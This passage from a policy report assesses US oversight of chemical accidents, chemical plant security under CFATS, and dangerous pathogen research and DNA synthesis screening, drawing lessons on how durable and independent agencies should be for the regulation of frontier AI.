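In March 2024 the Biden administration restored many of them and went further. Petroleum and chemical plants would have to carry out the analysis, and a higher-risk group would then have to adopt at least one practicable protective measure. That group consisted of plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use highly toxic hydrogen fluoride, and plants that had recently had a reportable accident. Most deadlines fell on 10 May 2027.

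On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to stop requiring existing plants to conduct the analysis or adopt measures, but to require an initial analysis for new Program 3 processes in any industry. It would either abolish outside audits or keep them for ten years at plants with two accidents in five years. Under the proposal, the public could search for nearby plants only by county, without a map. Comments closed in May, and an EPA spokesperson said the agency aimed to finish in late 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. At the start of December, EPA had not published a final rule.

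The 1996 programme has survived all this. Later additions have been easier to remove, because the statute lets EPA decide what is "reasonable" and a new administration can rewrite a rule without a vote in Congress. The administration only has to consult the public and give an explanation that satisfies the courts.

OSHA's standard has had the opposite problem, in that it is still largely the one from 1992. The Chemical Safety Board's *Public Comments Submitted by the CSB* lists responses to OSHA's requests in 2013 and 2022 for ideas on updating the standard, so the lack of change looks like drift. It also affects EPA, which must coordinate its requirements with OSHA's and now gives closer alignment as a reason for removing its own additions. EPA denies that this gives OSHA the leading role, but in practice alignment moves EPA's newer rule back towards OSHA's older one.

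### What the accident counts can show

EPA's main evidence for the rollback is that accidents were already falling. Plants reported 147 in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a drop of 45 per cent. The number of registered facilities also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the rate per 1,000 facilities fell by 41 per cent, from about 11.9 to 7.0. EPA gives the same accident totals once for all facilities and once for Program 3 facilities alone. Accidents fell either way, but the rates are correct only if the totals cover all facilities.

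Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit that works with former officials, found a rise instead. It counted 83 accidents in 2021 and 131 in 2025, according to Inside Climate News, and the number that injured or killed people rose from 60 to 89. The two trends could both be real, because PEER used reports to the Chemical Safety Board, which also come from plants outside EPA's programme, and its figures overlap with EPA's in only three years. Some of the rise may also come from better reporting, since the reporting duty was new in 2020, or from the recovery after the pandemic.

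Neither count shows what the rules achieved. That would require a comparison with similar plants not covered by the rules, but the federal rules apply nationwide. The closest comparison involves New Jersey, whose own programme requires plants to consider safer technology. In 2019 EPA observed that accident rates in places with such programmes were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a federal requirement would probably not work. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The 2022 conclusion is more convincing, though it leaves the safer technology requirement without statistical support.

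Cost is the strongest part of the case for the rollback. EPA estimates that it would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. Accidents at plants in the higher-risk group cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023, while the analysis and protective measures would cost those plants about $209 million a year. The requirements would have to prevent about 75 per cent of the accident losses to cover their cost, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would. EPA adds that a new process can bring new hazards, that owners know their plants best, and that the agency can seek safety measures through enforcement at plants that perform badly.

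However, average past losses are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. In 2019 a corroded pipe ruptured at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, causing explosions and releasing more than 5,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride. Property damage was about $750 million, equal to 2.7 years of those average losses. According to the Board, favourable winds spared the neighbouring district. Past losses don't include the harm a different wind would have caused, and EPA acknowledges that its figures leave out some kinds of damage.

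EPA also points out that 72 per cent of the plants in the higher-risk group had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023, and that most accidents with off-site effects happened at other plants. But the group's 662 plants were about 6 per cent of registered facilities and had 27 per cent of the accidents with off-site effects between 2014 and 2023. A recent accident is one way a plant enters the group, which accounts for some of that share. Even so, the figures do not seem to show that the 2024 rule picked the wrong plants.

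The administration also argues that disclosing information about hazardous chemicals makes plants more vulnerable to attack, as reported in Scientific American's *Back-to-Back Chemical Accidents Raise Alarm over EPA Push to Reduce Oversight*. The argument applies to the public search tool and has little to do with audits or safer technology. Protecting plants against attack was the job of a separate, temporary programme in the Department of Homeland Security.

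Critics reply that nobody could have evidence about the 2024 requirements yet. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) points out that EPA's accident data predate the rule's main provisions. Critics also say that EPA officials repeatedly asked them in meetings to prove that the rule should stay. Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* responds that EPA's own staff had already made that case in 2024. The critics are right about the timing, and if each administration withdraws a requirement before its deadline, supporters can never gather the evidence they need to defend it.

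EPA prefers enforcement at badly run plants, which is sensible in principle because it spares the well-run ones. But inspectors have to identify the badly run plants before a disaster, and OSHA failed to do that at Texas City.

### The Board's survival

The Board has come close to abolition several times. Congress authorised it in 1990, but it began operating only in 1998, partly because the Clinton administration had wanted OSHA and EPA to do its work. The Trump administration revived that argument in 2025, when it proposed closing the Board for duplicating the two agencies' capabilities, according to Control's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025). The administration also complained that the Board recommended policies without having the power to create or enforce them, according to Fisher Phillips' *Chemical Safety Board Likely to Shut Down*.

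Congress instead gave the Board $14 million for fiscal 2026, $400,000 less than the year before, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). The bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, but it was a large package, so the votes overstate support for the Board itself. By then Trump had proposed eliminating the Board in his budgets five times since 2017, without success, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The administration again requested no money for the Board for fiscal 2027, but by July 2026 the House's draft had restored the $14 million, according to the Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (2026).

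The chemical industry also wanted to keep the Board. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*, the American Chemistry Council, a trade association of chemical companies, lobbied the White House and Congress on the Board's behalf. Companies can learn from each other's accidents through the Board, which cannot fine them, so its lack of power may well have helped it survive.

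The claim of duplication is partly true, since OSHA and EPA can both investigate accidents. But neither is well placed to investigate its own failures, and the Board did investigate OSHA's after Texas City. The Board can also criticize EPA in public, which an office inside EPA could hardly do. In May 2026, with its own funding again in doubt, the Board told EPA that the proposed rollback was "a significant step backward", according to Safety+Health's *EPA’s proposed chemical safety revisions would ‘hinder’ good practices, safety board says*.

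The Board's influence still depends on others acting on its advice. Companies tend to follow it, according to TribLive, but regulators can be slower. In November 2026, the Board repeated a warning about equipment that lets operators shut off a leak from a safe distance. *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the Board's recommendations to EPA and OSHA on this equipment had been open for more than two years.

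### The arrangement on the five measures

*Authority* is fairly strong. OSHA and EPA can inspect plants and penalise them, and EPA can ask a court to order safety measures. But neither rule requires a plant to get approval before it starts a dangerous process, so much depends on later inspections. The Board's lack of authority is tolerable only because OSHA and EPA can regulate plants. An office that receives reports about frontier AI, with no regulator to act on them, would be in a weaker position than the Board.

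*Capacity* is the weakest point. Before 2005 OSHA had a detailed standard but few people who could check whether a refinery met it. The Board has just over 40 employees for the whole country, and its investigations fell years behind before it cleared the backlog in 2023.

*Priority* was low at OSHA until a disaster raised it. The changes of 2007 and 2015 suggest that a host agency can correct this by setting aside inspections for the rare hazard and giving staff proper credit for them, both of which Congress could have required in 1990.

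*Fit* is good for the chemicals on the lists and poor for those left off. Owners can easily see from a list whether a rule applies to them, but someone has to keep the list current, and an omission can last long after a disaster exposes it, as happened with ammonium nitrate. Laws that define frontier AI by a fixed amount of training computation carry a similar risk.

*Durability* varies with the legal form. The statute, the Board and the basic rules have lasted for decades, but EPA's additions since 2017 have depended on who was president. Legislators who want a safeguard to outlast a change of government would do better to write it into the statute than to leave it to the host agency's discretion.

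## Chemical plant security: a temporary programme in Homeland Security

OSHA and EPA regulate chemical plants to prevent accidents. From 2007 to 2023 the Department of Homeland Security also regulated some of them to prevent terrorism, under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The programme performed badly for its first five years and much better afterwards. It ended in July 2023 because its legal authority expired, even though the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it and the chemical industry wanted to keep it.

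### A stopgap in a spending law

Before September 2001, the release of toxic chemicals was mainly an environmental issue. After the attacks, officials also worried that terrorists might cause such a release. Legislators introduced bills on chemical plant security in four successive Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), but disagreed about how to regulate the plants. In October 2006, Congress instead added a short section to the Department of Homeland Security's annual spending law that required the department to issue security rules for high-risk plants. The department's authority under the section was to expire after three years.

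Congress has to pass spending laws, so provisions that would stall on their own can pass as part of them. The end date presumably helped too, since legislators who disliked the section could treat it as a stopgap. The department issued its interim rule, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), the following April and a final list of 322 chemicals in November.

Congress then repeatedly postponed the programme's end date. Shea's *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2014) gives it as 4 October 2014. That December, Congress replaced the section with a fuller statute, which ran until January 2019. Lawmakers later added 15 months, according to a House speech published by Vote Smart, and in 2020 extended the programme to July 2023.

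### How the programme worked

A plant that held a listed chemical above a threshold amount had to complete an online survey about its stock. The list covered chemicals that terrorists might release into a neighbourhood, steal to make a weapon, or sabotage. The department used the answers to decide whether the plant was high-risk. It placed high-risk plants in four tiers, with the most dangerous in tier 1.

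A high-risk plant then assessed its own weak points and wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards in areas such as perimeter security, access control and cybersecurity. The standards specified the results, and the owner chose the methods. A plant on a large campus, for example, could put barriers around the building that held the chemicals instead of fencing the whole site. Inspectors visited before the department approved a plan and returned to check that the plant was following it.

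The standard on background checks included a check against the government's terrorist watchlist, which only the government can search. Owners could send names to the department or rely on certain federal credentials whose holders the government already vetted. The watchlist checks began at the riskiest plants in December 2015 and expanded to the others from July 2019.

In 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, or 7 per cent of the roughly 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals. These figures come from *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The law exempted port facilities covered by the Maritime Transportation Security Act, public water systems, wastewater plants, and sites belonging to the Departments of Defense and Energy. Other agencies already oversaw these sites, but not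 always for the same hazard. A 2021 GAO review found that the exemptions left possible gaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

### A slow start and a recovery

Between 2007 and 2012 the department devoted about $442 million to the programme. In November 2011 the programme's director acknowledged in an internal memorandum, which leaked to the press a month later, that the department had not approved a single security plan, could not hire people with the right skills and had yet to develop a process for compliance inspections.

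GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) described how the reviews had gone wrong. Reviewers had no guidance on judging a plan as a whole, so they used the 18 standards as a checklist, contrary to the intent of the law. The department then tried having specialists read each plan in turn, but thousands of plans had to pass through one final reviewer. In July 2012 it switched to teams that reviewed each plan together and sent inspectors to help plants correct mistakes. It expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month, and GAO calculated that getting through the roughly 3,120 waiting plans at that rate would take another seven to nine years.

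The method for choosing high-risk plants was also poor. It counted possible deaths and injuries but ignored economic damage, and it treated every plant as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or defences. It used no information about actual threats for about 90 per cent of the plants in the tiers, and five-year-old information for the rest. In July 2014 a Senate committee reported that the department had not yet inspected 3,972 of 4,011 higher-risk plants for compliance, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

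The programme then improved quickly. It carried out 50 compliance inspections in fiscal 2014, 155 in 2015, 1,052 in 2016 and 1,571 in 2017, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). By February 2019 the department had cleared its backlog of plans, GAO told Congress. The department also rebuilt its risk method and reassessed more than 29,000 plants. It moved 889 previously excluded plants into the high-risk tiers and released 430 others, so the old method had evidently misclassified many.

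Industry groups gave some of the credit to the 2014 statute, which offered several years of certainty. The certainty probably helped, but the department had changed its review process more than two years earlier, after the leaked memorandum and under pressure from Congress and GAO. GAO's main remaining criticism in 2018 was that the department did not measure whether its inspections made plants less vulnerable.

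### How the programme lapsed

The House committee approved a two-year extension unanimously on 20 July 2023, a week before the deadline, and the full House passed it on 25 July. In the House debate, one member called it a "date-change bill" and hoped the committee would improve the programme later (Congressional Record, 2023).

On 26 July Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Their exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). Paul argued that companies already had reasons to protect their plants, that insurers would insist on fences, and that the rules were expensive for a government in debt and kept small firms out of the market. He also complained that the Senate committee had held no hearings on whether the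 programme worked, and that GAO had found much of it duplicative.

The complaint about duplication was partly right. GAO's 2021 review compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found some overlapping requirements in six of them. Explosives makers, for instance, also had to follow Justice Department rules. But the review also found gaps elsewhere, and overlap at some plants is a reason to exempt those plants or recognise the other agency's checks.

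The argument about incentives is weaker. Owners will protect their buildings and equipment, but they have less reason to spend money on preventing a theft that would harm strangers in another city, and insurers cannot search the terrorist watchlist.

In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Johnson Statement on House CFATS Reauthorization Proposal*, Senator Ron Johnson, an earlier critic of the programme, put its burden at $8.5 billion over ten years. Without a measure of how much the programme reduced risk, nobody could show that its benefits were worth that much.

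The companies that paid these costs, including Dow and BASF, still wanted the programme renewed, as did the American Chemistry Council and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Paul argued that big firms like rules that keep out smaller competitors. That may be true of some, but Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that groups representing small companies also supported the extension. Firms had already paid for their security measures, and many valued the watchlist checks and the inspectors' advice. Their support shows that they found the programme tolerable and useful, but not that it prevented attacks.

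Paul offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached a separate bill, the Duplication Scoring Act, which would check new legislation for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused because other committees had concerns about that bill. The Senate then left for its summer recess, and by 28 July the department had no authority to enforce the rules. A year later Paul was still blocking renewal, according to Florida Politics (2024). Chemical distributors were still lobbying for renewal in May 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Industry Still Wants CFATS Back* (2025).

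### What a sunset clause does to a veto

Veto points usually protect existing laws, but when a law has a sunset clause, opponents can end it by blocking a single renewal. The Senate could have got around Paul's objection by scheduling a debate and an ordinary vote, but that would have taken floor time, and too few senators ever thought the programme important enough to justify it.

The result does not match any of Mahoney and Thelen's four modes of change, since the rules ended and nothing replaced them. Competence did not protect the programme, which survived the years when it could not approve a plan and expired after it had become able to do its job.

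The programme's sunset clauses did not reliably lead Congress to review it, and each deadline put the whole programme at risk. There is still a reasonable case for such clauses. Johnson, who chaired the Senate committee in 2018, argued in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2018) that short authorisations force Congress to examine a programme and improve it. This worked in 2014, when renewal came with reforms. In 2018, after two years of oversight, Johnson's committee unanimously approved a five-year renewal with changes, but the House preferred a short extension without any. The 2023 bill again changed only the date.

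The choice of expiry date may also have mattered. An early version of the 2023 bill would have extended the programme to 30 September 2025, the end of the federal budget year, which would have made it easier to attach later extensions to spending bills, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS and Congress* (2023). The House passed a version that ran to 27 July 2025. By contrast, when EPA's authority to charge fees under the main federal chemicals law needed an extension in September 2026, a stopgap spending law provided it, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

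### After the expiry

By 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, was running the programme. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month against the watchlist and making about 160 inspections, more than a third of which found security gaps. These figures come from CISA's head of chemical security, Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. The checks and inspections stopped, and CISA no longer had up-to-date information on where dangerous chemicals were. Murray estimated that at least 200 more plants had acquired them within four months.

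Murray also wrote that CISA would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist among the 36,000 people whom it could not vet in those months. Over its lifetime the programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. At that rate, 36,000 people would include about one match, so Murray's claim is plausible. However, a match does not prove that someone was planning an attack. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 per match.

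Paul had predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, because companies would not tear down their fences. The fences probably did stay up, but they are of limited use if owners stop paying people to watch them. CISA has never assessed the effects of the expiry and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review, so there is little evidence on whether the lapse weakened security.

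In its 2026 report, GAO found that CISA officials, trade associations and companies all considered the loss of watchlist vetting the most serious problem. CISA still offered voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, but its active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it had cut most on-site assessments. Companies said they no longer knew whom to call. The staff losses came two years after the expiry, during cuts across the federal government, so the expiry alone does not explain them. But by then the inspectors had no legally required work to protect their jobs.

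GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting and ask Congress for new authority if necessary. The department rejected this, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns. It argued that its existing advice to companies was enough and asked GAO to treat the recommendation as implemented. GAO still lists it as open.

### The programme on the five measures

*Authority* was fairly strong while it lasted. The department could demand information, inspect plants, order corrections and impose fines, but it rarely used the last two powers. Its 3,553 compliance inspections up to May 2018 led to only two orders for corrective action, and penalties in other cases since fiscal 2015 came to less than $39,000. Officials said they preferred to help plants comply. Since July 2023, CISA has been able to advise plants but not to compel them to act.

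*Capacity* was poor at first, despite ample funding, because the department lacked suitable staff and a workable way to review plans. The department took more than five years to approve its first plans, and an office that has to judge AI developers' safety plans could face similar delays. Capacity was good by 2018 but largely gone by the end of 2025.

*Priority* was high because preventing terrorism, unlike the Coast Guard's environmental work, was the department's main purpose. CFATS also had its own division with no other duties, which avoided the problem that OSHA had at Texas City.

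*Fit* was mixed. The programme's list, unlike OSHA's and EPA's, included ammonium nitrate, but the programme relied on plants to report themselves, and the company at West, Texas, had not done so. Some local emergency planners also lacked data they needed. Of the 15 local emergency planning committees GAO interviewed in 2018, 13 had no access to the programme's data on plants in their area.

*Durability* was very weak, which in the end made the other four measures irrelevant. Legislators who want regular reviews of a new AI duty can require them without making the duty expire, as California did in SB 53. If a law can pass only with an end date, it is safer to match that date to the budget year, so that a spending bill can include the renewal.

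## Dangerous pathogens: biosecurity rules run by health and agriculture agencies

The United States relies mainly on existing health and agriculture agencies to oversee research on dangerous pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture license laboratories that hold certain germs and toxins, under a statute that covers both public and private laboratories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, attaches safety conditions to its grants. All three agencies also run their own laboratories, so they have to oversee some of their own colleagues.

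### From mail-order plague to a licensing system

In 1995 a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria after lying about the reason. A court convicted the buyer of mail and wire fraud, but the case showed how easily people could obtain such bacteria legally. In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous "select agents" and control their transfer, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's history. The department gave the task to CDC. As CDC later explained, only laboratories that wanted to transfer select agents had to register, so a laboratory could keep a stock without telling anyone.

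In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Congress soon barred certain people from handling select agents, and in 2002 it extended the controls on transfers to cover possession and use. It also gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs the select agent program jointly with CDC.

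A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent applies to one of the two agencies. The FBI checks the laboratory's staff, and inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The laboratory must appoint an official responsible for compliance, write security and safety plans, train its staff and keep records. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an inspection can take one person a day or ten people a couple of weeks. The program can suspend a laboratory's registration, and breaches can lead to fines. In 2007 CDC halted all select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report an infection, and the university later paid $1 million.

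These powers apply only to agents on the list, which had 66 entries in March 2017. Officials must review the list at least every two years, considering how much harm an agent does, how it spreads and whether treatments exist. Like the chemical lists and the compute thresholds in AI laws, this list is clear but can miss hazards, such as a dangerous experiment on an unlisted germ. For example, CDC did not add the virus that causes COVID-19, though in 2021 it added certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus. Britain and Canada avoid the problem by regulating all potentially hazardous pathogens, according to GAO.

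### Locks, vials and live anthrax

The program's best-known failures were accidents. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory sent colleagues anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of people. CDC then disclosed that it had also sent a flu sample contaminated with a much more dangerous strain. On 11 July it stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. That month NIH found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus.

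In May 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for 12 years, to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. A private company that had received a sample reported the problem. Nobody fell ill, but the program's inspections had missed it all that time.

GAO's 2017 report gives a likely reason. Experts told GAO that the program had put security ahead of safety because it grew out of fears of terrorism. Inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and checking inventory records, which the experts thought did little to prevent theft. Some laboratories complained of having to show that "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003. Meanwhile, the program left laboratories to verify that their own procedures were safe and effective. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*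 (2016) had found that nobody knew how many times between 2003 and 2015 laboratories had handled a pathogen as if it were harmless after failing to make it so.

APHIS officials defended the emphasis on security as the program's mandate. They added that an inspector can easily check whether a door has a lock, but not whether staff work safely. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this result. Because it happened within a single program whose only job was to control dangerous pathogens, it shows that even a dedicated office can neglect the part of its work that is hard to measure.

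In January 2017 the agencies revised their regulations to require laboratories to validate the procedures that had failed at Dugway. By 2020 the program was also scheduling inspections according to each laboratory's size, agents and past compliance. GAO had recommended that the program identify the riskiest activities, and it accepted this change as meeting the recommendation, although the scores used for scheduling mostly rate whole laboratories.

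### Agencies that inspect their own laboratories

GAO considers an overseer independent if it is structurally separate from the bodies it oversees. Neither CDC nor APHIS meets that standard. In 2003 CDC moved its part of the program to an office with no registered laboratories. A 2012 agreement made APHIS the lead inspector for CDC's laboratories. An amendment in March 2015 made CDC the lead inspector for the Agriculture Department's laboratories.

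Later in 2015, APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories, including a laboratory that APHIS owned. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment. CDC inspectors also continued to help inspect CDC laboratories because they knew more about human diseases.

Some evidence also suggests that enforcement was uneven. HSToday reports that the program referred several laboratories for investigation after they failed to inactivate pathogens fully, but did not refer two such incidents in 2014 at the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department. GAO noted that the program had no written criteria for these decisions. Two cases are too few to establish favouritism, but clear criteria would have made it easier to rule out.

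According to GAO, CDC and APHIS have carried out all 11 of its 2017 recommendations. A joint procedure now requires them to inspect each other's laboratories, and an outside review of the program's independence, completed in 2019, led to further changes. The conflict of interest was also fairly limited, because federal bodies made up 13 per cent (about 30) of the 230 organisations registered in 2024, and only some of those belonged to CDC or APHIS.

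### Safety conditions from a research funder

NIH's conflict of interest is broader, because it funds much of the research whose risks it assesses. Its role began in 1976, when it issued guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The guidelines apply to institutions that receive NIH support and rely largely on biosafety committees at those institutions. In 1977, Congress considered bills to extend the guidelines to industry, but passed none.

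Later policies addressed "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Scientists do some of this work to learn how microbes spread and cause disease, but an accident or deliberate misuse could start an epidemic.

| Year | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | NIH proposed a replacement in August 2026 |
| 2012 | Federal review of funded research on 15 listed agents | Replaced in 2026 |
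| 2014 | Matching duties for research institutions | Replaced in 2026 |
| 2014 | Pause in funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | Ended in 2017 |
| 2017 | Extra review of proposals that might create a pandemic pathogen | Replaced in 2026 |
| 2024 | A single, wider policy to replace the earlier reviews | Never took full effect |
| 2025 | Executive order suspending risky research and ordering a new policy | In force |
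| 2026 | Ban on funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Agencies are putting it into effect |

Under the 2017 policy, NIH decided which of the projects it wanted to fund should go to its parent department for extra review. It therefore had to support and restrain the same scientists, a combination that Carrigan associated with poor performance.

The practical case for giving a funder this role is that it employs people who understand the science, sees proposals before the work begins, and can refuse money without going to court. Outsiders have struggled to judge how well the reviews worked. In February 2026, GAO recommended that the department publish key information about them.

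The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The replacement appeared on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late.

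### The ban of 2026 and its critics

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy also bans federally funded life sciences research in countries of concern.

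If a project might produce one of these outcomes, the researcher and a committee at the institution must assess its risks and benefits. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to recommend whether the funding agency should support the project. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern. Researchers or institutions that violate the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

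The policy calls this an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and receive its recommendations, and it can include government officials. It should still be a more detached judge than NIH alone, because its members must have no conflicts of interest and it must publish an annual report. But it could become a bottleneck, as the last reviewer of security plans did at the Department of Homeland Security.

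The definition no longer uses the earlier lists of named agents, so it can cover a germ that nobody thought to list, but researchers find it much harder to know whether it applies to them. They must flag any outcome that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and they can lose funding for failing to recognise a danger, which gives them good reason to avoid the whole area.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it aims to discourage infectious disease research in general. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, includes both views.

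The suspensions that followed the 2025 order support part of this criticism. They halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to treatment. Some antibody research also stopped, although critics saw no direct link between it and pathogens. The suspensions remain in force until agencies issue guidance and the new reviews begin. Other experts warn that losing such research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

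Nobody yet knows whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes, but the tuberculosis cases suggest that officials applied it too broadly at first. The cases also show that a funder is not always too lenient as a regulator. A government that wants to stop research can use the power to withhold grants as easily as an agency that wants to protect research.

### What conditions on grants miss

The government can introduce grant conditions quickly because it can set terms for its own money without a new law. But these conditions give it little power over anyone who does not want the money. A footnote in the 2026 policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a statute.

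A funding condition covers more private work when it applies to the whole institution rather than only to the funded project. The 2026 policy's ban covers only federally funded projects, but the policy also requires universities with federal life sciences funding to evaluate their other research and report risky projects every year. Companies without federal funding have no such duty, though the government encourages them to follow equivalent procedures and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for future funds.

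NIH's own guidelines will probably keep the same limit. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, but they would still be a condition of NIH awards, according to NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026). Private laboratories that take no NIH money would therefore still not be covered, fifty years after the first guidelines.

The leading developers of frontier AI raise most of their money privately, so conditions on research grants would hardly affect them. Conditions on government contracts would have more influence, but only over companies that want to sell to the government.

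### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Rules on synthetic DNA have the same weakness. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check whether an order resembles a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. Scientists' synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 exposed the danger, and private bodies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

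In 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) tried to make screening a condition of federal research money. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* told funding agencies to require that researchers buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. The May 2025 executive order required a replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. These dates come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

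The new policy is stricter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening tools instead of relying mainly on suppliers' assurances. The health department, working with the Agriculture Department, will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They take full effect in October 2027.

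The policy directly binds only recipients of federal life sciences money. Suppliers that want those customers may choose to screen every order, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Major American suppliers therefore support a law for the whole market, so that competitors can't save money by skipping the checks. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in asking Congress for such a law.

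Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are pending in Congress. NTI's specialists hope for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. They want the Department of Commerce to write the rules and its agency NIST to test the tools. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) instead suggested clearer authority under the select agent laws or a similar statute.

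Each agency that could host the screening rules has a drawback. CDC and APHIS know pathogens and already regulate private laboratories, but their program has concentrated on listing dangerous pathogens and securing the laboratories that hold them. NIST has the technical skill, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) identifies regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, as one of the main risks for any screening law. The paper also argues that requiring suppliers to screen orders if they want to sell in the United States could lead foreign suppliers to do so without a treaty.

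### Would an independent body do better?

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M University's Bush School, proposes a federal agency separate from every body that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. It cites aviation, finance, chemical production and nuclear power as fields with independent oversight. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* also lists independent federal review as one option for Congress.

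Officials in the Select Agent Program gave GAO several reasons to keep the program within CDC and APHIS. Inspectors can ask the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and the program can draw on the agencies' money and administrative staff. CDC officials also said their emergency office had helped them respond quickly to the Dugway shipments. Many laboratory representatives and some of GAO's experts agreed that the present structure had benefits.

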